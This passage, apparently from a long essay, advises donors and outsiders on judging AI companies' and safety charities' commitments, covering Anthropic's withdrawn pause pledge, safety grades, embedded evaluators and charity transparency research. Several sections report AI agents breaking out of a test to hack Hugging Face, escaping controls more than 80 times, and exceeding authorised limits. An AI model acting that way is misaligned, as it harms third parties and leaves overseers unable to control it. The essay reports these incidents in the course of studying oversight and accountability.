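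Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February without that promise. Anthropic now argues that one developer pausing while others carried on without strong safeguards "could result in a world that is less safe" (quoted in Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*). The policy still provides for a delay, but only if Anthropic's own leaders decide both that the company has a significant lead over its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is serious.

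Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The new version did add things that outsiders can use, including regular risk reports and rules for external review.

Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some of them now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless.

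Anthropic's old promise to pause is better described as withdrawn than broken, because nobody has shown that a model became too capable for its safeguards while the promise was in force. Anthropic had also promised from the start to update the policy regularly. But the withdrawal is evidence about its commitment. A promise to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, because that is when a company has the most to lose by pausing. Anthropic already had strong rivals in September 2023, so it could have made the same argument against pausing alone then. An outsider who gave it credit for the promise in 2023 should take most of that credit back.

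Anthropic's argument may still be correct. If a pause would let a more careless company take the lead, an organisation that cared only about safety might also refuse to pause alone. But an uncommitted company would make the same argument, so outsiders can't use it to tell which kind Anthropic is. They can learn more from what Anthropic does about the causes it named. If the lack of regulation is one reason it can't pause, it should support rules that would bind both it and its competitors, even when those rules would cost it money.

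An outsider also needs dated copies, as this case shows. Anthropic had reached version 3.3 by 26 May 2026, three months after version 3.0. It publishes a marked-up comparison with each of these later versions, so readers can find the changes in minutes.

### Scoring many promises at once

A single promise may be unrepresentative, and a critic can always pick the worst one. Judging many companies by the same questions can reduce this problem. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, on subjects such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Apple signed later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and rated all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed.

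OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of the promised protection. A company might have good reasons to keep its security measures private, and it would then score zero even if they were excellent.

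The wording of the commitments also left a loophole. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 made promises only about models more powerful than any in the industry at the time. One of these companies could therefore release its most powerful model yet without the commitments applying to it, provided that a competitor already had a better one. For the eight companies that signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to the signing company's own most advanced model.

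The newest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development. It collected public documents and answers to a company survey up to 3 June, and sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts graded nine companies, and each expert chose how much weight to give the indicators. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential. The table shows the results for the top three companies, taken from the institute's two-page summary.

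| Area | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | 9 | B− | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B− | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | C | C− |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | B− | B− |
| Overall | 37 | C+ | C | C |

All three companies got their best grade for sharing information and their worst for existential safety, which covers the dangers that safety organisations say they exist to reduce. Information sharing also has more indicators than any other area, so a company can improve its grade by publishing documents without changing how it treats a dangerous model. The institute lists improvements that would take "relatively modest effort", and for four of the nine companies these include publishing a full safety framework. eWeek warns in *No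 Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

The experts also looked at conduct, and criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping their pledges to pause. The institute recommended that Anthropic reverse its change. Yet Anthropic's overall grade was C+ both in the previous edition, before it withdrew its pledge, and in this one. Someone who followed only the overall grade would have missed the most important change in Anthropic's commitments that year.

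Some of the experts the institute chose publicly support slowing AI down, so they may grade every company more harshly than other experts would. That would affect the grades more than the ranking. The grades also don't reflect the Hugging Face attack in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked another company, because it happened after the June deadline.

### Acts that cost something

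Scores based on documents leave out much of what companies give up. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, offers a way to sort such sacrifices. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published it for governments that want to read one another's intentions, and CSET's *Decoding Intentions* summary warns that signals "can be noisy". In the paper's terms, CSET counts a promise as credible if whoever made it will pay a political, reputational or monetary price for backing down. The CSET researchers describe four ways to make a signal costly:

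- Tying hands: making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs: paying at the start, with no way to get the money back.
- Instalment costs: continuing to pay over time.
- Reducible costs: paying at the start but recovering some of the cost later, depending on what one does.

"Decoding Intentions", a 2023 paper on costly signals in AI, gives Anthropic as an example of a company taking on instalment costs, meaning costs that continue over time, because it held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on the board of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI at the time, so loyalty to her own company does not explain the paper's praise for Anthropic. But outsiders could not easily tell how good Claude was when Anthropic held it back, or how much Anthropic lost by waiting.

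Anthropic's promise to pause constrained it only as much as the penalty for withdrawing the promise, which seems to have been small. Critics complained, but Anthropic stayed at the top of the safety index and listed its shares in November. Other companies may conclude that they can withdraw such a promise with little penalty, which would make similar promises weaker evidence of commitment in future.

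OpenAI gave up more in its response to the Hugging Face attack. The table lists three of the company's decisions and other reasons it could have had for them. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

| What OpenAI did in 2026 | What it gave up | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | Time on its next models | Another attack could have brought lawsuits, and its test environment needed repair anyway |
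| Announced in September that it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, after an agent got round its internet controls | More time, with no fixed end | California had opened an investigation |
| Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests | Sales of the new model | Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and GPT-6 Astra had only just come out |

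All three decisions reduced a danger and also protected OpenAI from trouble. They are better evidence of its commitment than a new mission statement, but they should raise an outsider's estimate of that commitment only a little, because a company that cared only about its share price might have done the same.

The shelved release is perhaps the best evidence of the three. The Wall Street Journal reported it from inside information, and a company that mainly wanted credit for caution would more likely have announced it. However, a company in any industry would have reason enough to delay a faulty product. OpenAI would give stronger evidence if it held back a model that worked well and that customers wanted, because of a danger mostly to other people.

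The pauses came after the attack, when OpenAI already faced pressure to act. A pause before anyone outside had noticed a problem would have been stronger evidence of its priorities.

### Evidence that the organisation did not choose to publish

Staff can see whether a company keeps promises about its internal work, but they may not be free to say so. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Before then, an outsider might have assumed that few former employees had complaints because few voiced any, but the agreements made their silence almost useless as evidence.

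Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI in April, refused to sign even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, though he could still have been wrong. In August 2024 he told Fortune that about half of the staff who worked on the long-term dangers of AI had left. According to The Decoder, Altman said OpenAI had removed the clauses in May so that employees could feel comfortable raising concerns.

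Other companies use similar agreements. The Future of Life Institute gives Meta reasonable marks for its written whistleblowing policy, but says Meta undermines the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. An outsider reading a whistleblowing policy should therefore also ask what departing employees have to sign.

Accounts from insiders are easy to count twice. Fortune (2025) describes *The OpenAI Files*, which two watchdog groups compiled from legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts. The collection saves outsiders a lot of searching, but repeating a story that Fortune reported first adds no new evidence for it. Each entry on the promise list should name the original witness or document wherever possible.

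Lawsuits can produce evidence that a company would not volunteer. Elon Musk's case against OpenAI led to sworn testimony from Zico Kolter about delayed releases, which favoured OpenAI. The case also revealed private notes from 2017 in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, worried that it would be a lie to say they were committed to the nonprofit if they switched to a for-profit a few months later. He wrote the notes about a year after OpenAI had told the tax authority that it did not plan to develop commercial products. OpenAI replied that Musk had quoted them out of context.

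Musk owns a competing AI company, and lawyers on both sides choose the documents that help their case. OpenAI's new structure survived the trial in 2026, but a court decides only whether someone broke the law, so an outsider can still use the documents to judge what OpenAI's leaders intended.

California's lawsuit of November 2026 bears more directly on safety promises. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times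 during testing.

The admission is the strongest evidence, because OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate the number. But the public knows of it only through OpenAI's opponent in the case, and the complaint does not make clear how serious each incident was. No court has tested the allegations. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, and that the state was singling it out for something every major AI company had found.

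On 16 September, in the middle of this dispute, OpenAI published rules for disclosing such incidents and promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", as Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has since refused to give his office detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. Outsiders can test the promise by comparing the number of incidents OpenAI has described publicly with 80. They can also check the dates, because Reuters found that AI companies often disclosed escapes weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

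### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed first, in an essay. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised evaluators "employee-like access", in the words of Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

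Embedded evaluators could fill the biggest gap in the promise list. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they can check that the company is keeping its safety commitments. At OpenAI, such evaluators could have seen how many chips the superalignment team received.

Anthropic and OpenAI have delivered different things. The table compares the terms Anthropic gave METR with those OpenAI gave three of its four assessors.

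| Evaluator | Size and length | What it can examine | Whom it can talk to | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; no announced end | Internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague, apart from customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Its own assessments without approval; Anthropic can require cuts only in narrow categories set in advance |
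| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Approved staff; others only if OpenAI is involved | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential facts, but not because they are unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | First of two planned assessments | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access that the two sides agree on | Terms less clear |
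| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a longer study planned for 2027 | Selected models and OpenAI's own alignment tests | Approved researchers | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The details of METR's arrangement with Anthropic come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR can tell the public if it thinks text was cut without justification, as long as it does not reveal that text. The other assessor at OpenAI, Goodfire, studies what happens inside models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it closer to a contractor than an auditor.

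Anthropic has largely kept its promise in METR's case, and METR takes no money from AI companies. The arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, is weaker. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they assess, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work and that the two already run a joint business group. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, so it may not be strictly dependent, but it could still lose business over a harsh report.

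OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise so far, because the assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages or talk to staff without asking permission, as employees can. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He also notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. OpenAI can probably claim to have kept the Accord's looser pledge, so the promise list should have separate entries for that pledge and Altman's promise.

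OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to talk to staff not on the approved list. If later agreements give assessors employee-like access, an outsider should change the verdict from "not kept so far" to "kept late".

Contact with evaluators may also be risky for staff. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*) that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whichever account is right, an employee who reads about the case may hesitate to tell an evaluator about a problem.

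Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the group insisted on the right to explain the limits on its work. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, though, Apollo can say so publicly. Those refusals are worth looking for first in Apollo's reports, because they show which subjects OpenAI was least willing to have checked.

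By December 2026, the companies had provided access, but most of the findings were still to come. Apollo's four months will end in about March 2027 if they began with the announcement on 16 November. Outsiders can already compare the terms of access with the promises.

The companies agreed to all these arrangements voluntarily and could later end them. Illinois will require audits from 2028, which companies covered by the law will find harder to refuse. But a legal duty does not make an audit thorough. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a scale of four assurance levels from AVERI, an institute that develops standards for auditing AI companies. When the first Illinois audits appear, outsiders should check who chose and paid the auditor, and whether the auditor compared the company's conduct with its published promises or only confirmed that it had the required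 documents.

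## Deciding whether the public record is enough

Outsiders could read audits, risk reports and court papers for months, but a donor eventually has to decide whether to give. Brandon Reinhart and Holden Karnofsky came to different decisions about the Singularity Institute (SI), roughly a year apart. In 2011, Reinhart decided to give more than he had first pledged. Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) argued that withholding money from SI would probably serve its mission better than giving.

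Both men relied mainly on public information, and they often drew different conclusions from the same facts.

| Evidence | Reinhart, 2011 | Karnofsky, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| The theft of 2009 | A loss that SI was trying to recover through legal action | A major failure of hiring or internal controls |
| The Singularity Summit, SI's conference | Its clearest success, which also paid for itself | A place to hear SI's best-known supporters, who seemed to disagree with it |
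| Papers, talks and programmes | A long list of milestones | Low output per person, and much activity unconnected to the goal |

Reinhart mainly asked whether SI handled its money well, and tax returns are good evidence about that. Karnofsky asked whether the work served the goal. He imagined that SI had built an AI it believed to be friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked SI's reasoning. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, because nobody would have tested the theory by experiment. He also thought it more than 90% likely that SI's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant. If he was right, good bookkeeping would not make SI worth funding, and it might even do harm by helping SI pursue a dangerous plan for longer.

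The two assessments are therefore compatible. A donor could accept both Reinhart's view of the accounts and Karnofsky's view of the work, and would then not donate. Reinhart knew his check was incomplete. In *SIAI* he listed questions for later, such as whether SI had a plan for particular research problems and what it would do with more money. He also suggested asking GiveWell, Karnofsky's organisation, for advice. Neither man expressed doubts about the staff's sincerity, so they did not disagree about commitment.

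Some of SI's supporters told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of success justified a gift because the goal was so important. He rejected this argument, and noted that SI's most prominent people did too. A donor who accepted it would have no reason to check anything, since hardly any evidence could reduce the chance of success to zero.

### What changed Karnofsky's mind

In a post for GiveWell (2010), Karnofsky called the risks and benefits of AI enormous and regretted that many people laughed at the subject, but he did not think SI was a strong opportunity for donors. By 2016 he was advocating funding for work on AI risk. He explained the change in a blog post, Karnofsky (2016), *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, and in a longer personal account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had also come to think better of the effective altruism community,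 whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. The change did not extend to MIRI's research, which Open Philanthropy still doubted that year.

Before 2012, he thought the most important fact about SI was that so few experts endorsed it. He guessed that they had strong objections and weren't bothering to state them. The table lists the main things that changed his view of the danger.

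| What moved him | Could an outsider have seen it? |
|---|---|
| After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, friends who worked in AI gave him the impression that their colleagues ignored the danger without having concrete reasons to dismiss it | No, these were private conversations |
| *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, made arguments much like MIRI's and received a lot of positive attention | Yes, in reviews and public comments |
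| Reports from an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico suggested that experts had no strong hidden objections | Partly; an open letter followed the conference |
| Progress in machine learning made AI that acts on its own look easier to build than he had expected | Yes, in published research |
| MIRI improved its operations | Partly, in its plans and accounts |

Only the last row concerns anything MIRI would disclose about itself, and Karnofsky does not say whether he learned of the improvements from its disclosures. A donor who read only MIRI's tax returns and annual reviews would have missed nearly everything that persuaded Karnofsky. Donors should therefore spend some of their time reading what independent experts write about the problem MIRI works on.

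Karnofsky mistakenly took the experts' silence as a sign of objections, when many of them had not considered the question. He concluded that no academic field yet had the relevant expertise. Outsiders make the same mistake if they take former employees' silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, so it is better to ask two of them than to guess.

Karnofsky also changed his standard of evidence. He had been pessimistic about any project without the feedback loops he found missing at SI. Then he read more about the history of philanthropy and science, and learned of institutions such as Bell Labs that had produced great value with little competition or accountability. He wrote that he was not certain he had been right to change his mind. Two careful outsiders can therefore read the same documents and disagree because only one of them insists on measurable progress.

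### Do donors reward disclosure?

Candid, a nonprofit that runs a database of American charities, awards a Seal of Transparency to those that add to the information the tax authority publishes. A Bronze seal requires little more than a name, a mission statement and an address, while a Platinum seal requires a strategy, goals and measures of impact. Harris and Neely (2021), in *Determinants and Consequences of Nonprofit Transparency*, began with a sample of over 14,000 nonprofits and found that more transparent ones later received more in contributions. Harold (2020), in *Research shows nonprofit transparency matters*, reports that they examined about 6,300 of these closely, and that seal holders received 53% more the following year than nonprofits without a seal. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Transparency Boosts Donations Even for Struggling Charities, Study Finds* reports that moving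 up a level, for instance from Bronze to Silver, was associated with a 26% increase.

Clerkin, Hollander and colleagues (2025), in *Do Nonprofits With a Candid Seal of Transparency Raise More Funds?*, repeated the analysis for Candid with 148,786 charities. They found that seal holders received 62% more in contributions in 2023, after adjusting for each charity's estimated likelihood of earning a seal, its assets, its fundraising costs and several other differences.

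The seal probably did not cause all of this difference. The adjustments listed for the final comparison do not include each charity's contributions from the year before. In 2022, charities with Platinum seals already averaged $5.8 million in contributions, against $2.0 million for those that had never claimed their Candid profile. Charities also need a seal to receive donations through Apple Pay, so a seal could raise income without increasing donors' trust. Candid has an interest in the result, but Clerkin and colleagues concede that only a randomised experiment could prove the cause.

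Harris and Neely also found that nonprofits with stronger governance and better performance were more transparent. Harold describes "performance" here as governance, finance and operations, not success at the charity's purpose. The newer data show how little these measures can tell a donor. About 73% of Platinum holders had their accounts audited, compared with 46% of charities with unclaimed profiles, but the two groups spent almost the same share of their money on programmes (80% and 81%). The Chronicle reports that even organisations that performed poorly received more donations after they disclosed more.

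Studies of ratings have found smaller effects. In *Charity Watchdogs and the Limits of Information-Based Regulation*, Prakash and Szper (2011) followed 90 nonprofits in Washington State from 2004 to 2007 and found that changes in their Charity Navigator ratings tended not to affect donations. They also interviewed 10 charities, which believed that donors relied on familiarity, word of mouth and a nonprofit's visibility in its community.

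*Charity Ratings* (Yörük, 2016) compared charities just above and just below the thresholds at which Charity Navigator turns a numerical score into an extra star. Two such charities may be nearly identical, but donors see different star ratings. Among 5,400 charities, an extra star usually made little difference to donations. Smaller charities, which according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy had less than $8.5 million in assets and relatively low fundraising costs, received 19.5% more with the extra star.

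This comparison works only if charities can't choose which side of a threshold they land on. Mayo found in *Navigating the Notches* that charities cluster just above the thresholds, partly by misreporting their figures, which makes Yörük's result less certain. She estimated that a fourth star raises contributions by 6%. In The Conversation's *Charities can get a 6% donations boost*, she reports that larger charities gained more, so she and Yörük disagree about who benefits most. According to The NonProfit Times' *Episode 47*, she found no effect on contributions when a charity's rating fell.

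Only some of this carries over to AI safety research. The largest group in Candid's sample, 37%, provided human services, and an average over thousands of such charities is a poor guide to MIRI, which has depended on a few very large gifts. But safety organisations can probably raise more money by disclosing more, so uncommitted ones have a reason to disclose too. A charity can provide the information for a Bronze seal in about 15 minutes (Sato, 2025, *Transparency boosts contributions to nonprofits*), so the seal alone is almost no evidence of commitment.

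### The case against asking for more

Staff who write reports for outsiders have less time for research. SI's 2011 plan took more than 100 hours, which would cost $10,000 at $100 an hour, or nearly 2% of its 2009 budget. That is a good reason not to demand a new report for every donor, but a weak one for withholding documents that staff have already written, such as a list of cancelled projects. The burden shrinks as an organisation grows. The same 100 hours would have cost MIRI about 0.15% of its 2024 spending.

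More seriously, staff may shift their effort to whatever outsiders can measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in a 1991 article about workers who divide their effort among several tasks. In a simplified version, a researcher is happy to work 40 hours a week and does not mind how she divides them between difficult theory, which nobody can measure, and short papers, which anyone can count. On a flat salary, she will divide her time as her employer asks. If the employer adds $500 for each paper, every hour of theory costs her money, so she spends all 40 hours on papers. If the papers are worthless without the theory, the employer would do better to pay only the salary.

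Charities seem to change their behaviour to earn better ratings. Mayo found that their efforts to reach the next star had as large an effect as halving their administrative spending, though some of the change was misreporting. Szper found in a later article that ratings affect how nonprofits report their finances on Form 990. Donors can reduce the pressure to score well by asking what staff tried, including work that can't be counted, and by not tying the next grant to a number.

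Publication can also do harm, which was one of MIRI's reasons for keeping research secret. This argument applies to technical results and some security details, but not to the director's salary, the number of staff who left or the number of projects the organisation cancelled. If an organisation cites danger to justify secrecy, a donor can ask which of the unpublished items are dangerous.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill objected more generally in *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, that greater openness had not produced greater trust. She argued that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that people may write less honestly when they know the public will read their words. She also argued that readers gain little from large amounts of information they cannot test.

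O'Neill is right that a thousand pages can leave a donor no wiser. But publishing can be useful without increasing trust, if it helps donors judge whether the organisation deserves it. O'Neill herself wanted people to decide whom to trust by checking and asking questions. A published forecast helps them do that in a way a brochure doesn't, because anyone can later compare it with the result. Her point that publication can make people less honest is harder to answer, because staff will probably write blander minutes if they expect donors to read them. An organisation can limit this by keeping its working discussions private and publishing the resulting decisions.

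### Matching the check to the decision

In 2016 Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours reviewing MIRI's research for Open Philanthropy. At $100 an hour, his work would have cost $10,000, which is 2% of the $500,000 grant that followed but twice the value of a $5,000 gift. Open Philanthropy could also use his findings in later years, and $10,000 is less than 0.1% of the roughly $14.6 million it granted MIRI in four grants from 2016 to 2020. The whole review cost more because it also involved several advisers and outside experts.

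The public record is enough for a donor when no further check that is worth its cost has a realistic chance of changing the decision. How much checking is worthwhile depends partly on the size of the gift. In an invented example, a thorough check has a 10% chance of revealing that a gift would achieve nothing, in which case the donor would find a good use for the money elsewhere. On average, the check saves 10% of the gift. That is $500 on a gift of $5,000, which would justify five hours of work at $100 an hour, and $50,000 on a gift of $500,000, which would justify 500 hours.

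The table compares four options for someone with $5,000 to give. The times are rough estimates, and the costs again assume $100 an hour.

| Option | Time | Cost | What the donor can learn or gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short check of filings | 2 hours | $200 | Signs of theft, large raises or dependence on a few donors | Almost nothing about whether the research is useful |
| Published evaluation | 1 hour | $100 | A specialist's view of the work | It may be out of date, or its author may be too close to the organisation |
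| Fund that decides on donors' behalf | 1 hour | $100 | The benefit of a much longer investigation | The donor has to trust the fund's managers instead |
| Conversation with staff | 3 hours, with preparation | $300 | Current plans, and who is working on what | Staff choose what to mention, and lose working time |

A conversation can reveal things that no filing would include. When Karnofsky (2011) asked SI's staff to list everything it was doing, the first item in his notes was an idea for a panel of experts to make sense of research on popular subjects such as diet and nutrition. A donor could not have guessed this from the institute's name, which referred to artificial intelligence. In Open Philanthropy's transcript of the October 2013 meeting with MIRI, Karnofsky asked what Paul Christiano was doing and learned that he was extending a mathematical result from a workshop the previous November.

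Most organisations can answer a short email from a $50 donor, even if they cannot spare an hour for every such donor. "Which project did you cancel last year, and why?" is a better question than "How is the research going?", because a vague answer to it is easier to notice.

A donor giving $5,000 should probably start with a recent evaluation and a short check of the filings, which together cost $300, or 6% of the gift. If nobody independent has evaluated the organisation in the past few years, giving to a fund is better than searching for longer. Three hours is too long to spend deciding on a $100 gift.

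### Relying on other people's judgement

Karnofsky suggested in 2012 that donors determined to reduce existential risk could put their money into a donor-advised fund, an account from which they recommend grants later. They could put "existential risk" in its name, and one person could set it up for several donors. He thought openly withholding money in this way would give SI a reason to improve. Sharing a fund also makes investigation affordable. If a hundred people contribute $5,000 each, for a total of $500,000, a 100-hour investigation costs each of them $100.

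Donors who delegate the decision still have to judge the person who makes it. In a small field, evaluators often share friends, former employers and funders with the people they assess. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part in his change of mind. By then he had much stronger ties to the effective altruism community and shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. Beckstead also led Open Philanthropy's investigation of MIRI that year.

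Outsiders can't easily tell whether such closeness biased Karnofsky or taught him something. When he had less contact with AI researchers, he misunderstood their silence, and he corrected this by getting to know more of them. A rule against evaluators with any ties to the field would exclude many of the people who know it best. Requiring evaluators to disclose their ties is more practical, and Karnofsky's disclosure let readers decide how much to discount his opinion.

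Sharing a funder with an organisation may bias an evaluator more than sharing friends with it. If one foundation pays most of the costs of both a fund and a research group, the fund's managers may hesitate to write that the group wastes its money, because they would also be criticising their own funder's judgement. A donor can check whether the evaluator has ever published a negative verdict on an organisation close to it. It also helps to find out whom each evaluator talked to, because two favourable reports based on conversations with the same three people are not much better evidence than one.

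### What a researcher needs

A donor can act on a private conversation without disclosing it, but someone who studies safety organisations has to let readers check each claim. This is why Karnofsky's 2012 critique, which he based only on public information, is so useful to later researchers.

Researchers also need old versions of documents, which can easily disappear. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that the best statement of his views from 2007 to 2011 was a document linked from GiveWell's public discussion group, which GiveWell had already discontinued. He posted the 2016 account as a personal Google document, which its owner can edit or delete. Gwern.net keeps its own copy of the account, so researchers do not have to depend on the original. Outsiders' work can also be incomplete. A December 2011 notice on Reinhart's post promises figures from SI's 2010 return by the end of that week, but the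 post lists returns only up to 2009.

A donor deciding about one organisation can manage without knowing how others failed, but a researcher studying whether candid organisations last longer also needs records of those that closed. Suppose 20 safety groups published candid reviews of their own work, and eight later shut down and let their websites lapse. A researcher searching for such reviews today would find 12 groups, all still running, and might conclude that candour helps organisations survive. To prevent this, a group that is closing could deposit its plans, accounts and a list of its abandoned projects with a public archive before it stops paying for its website.
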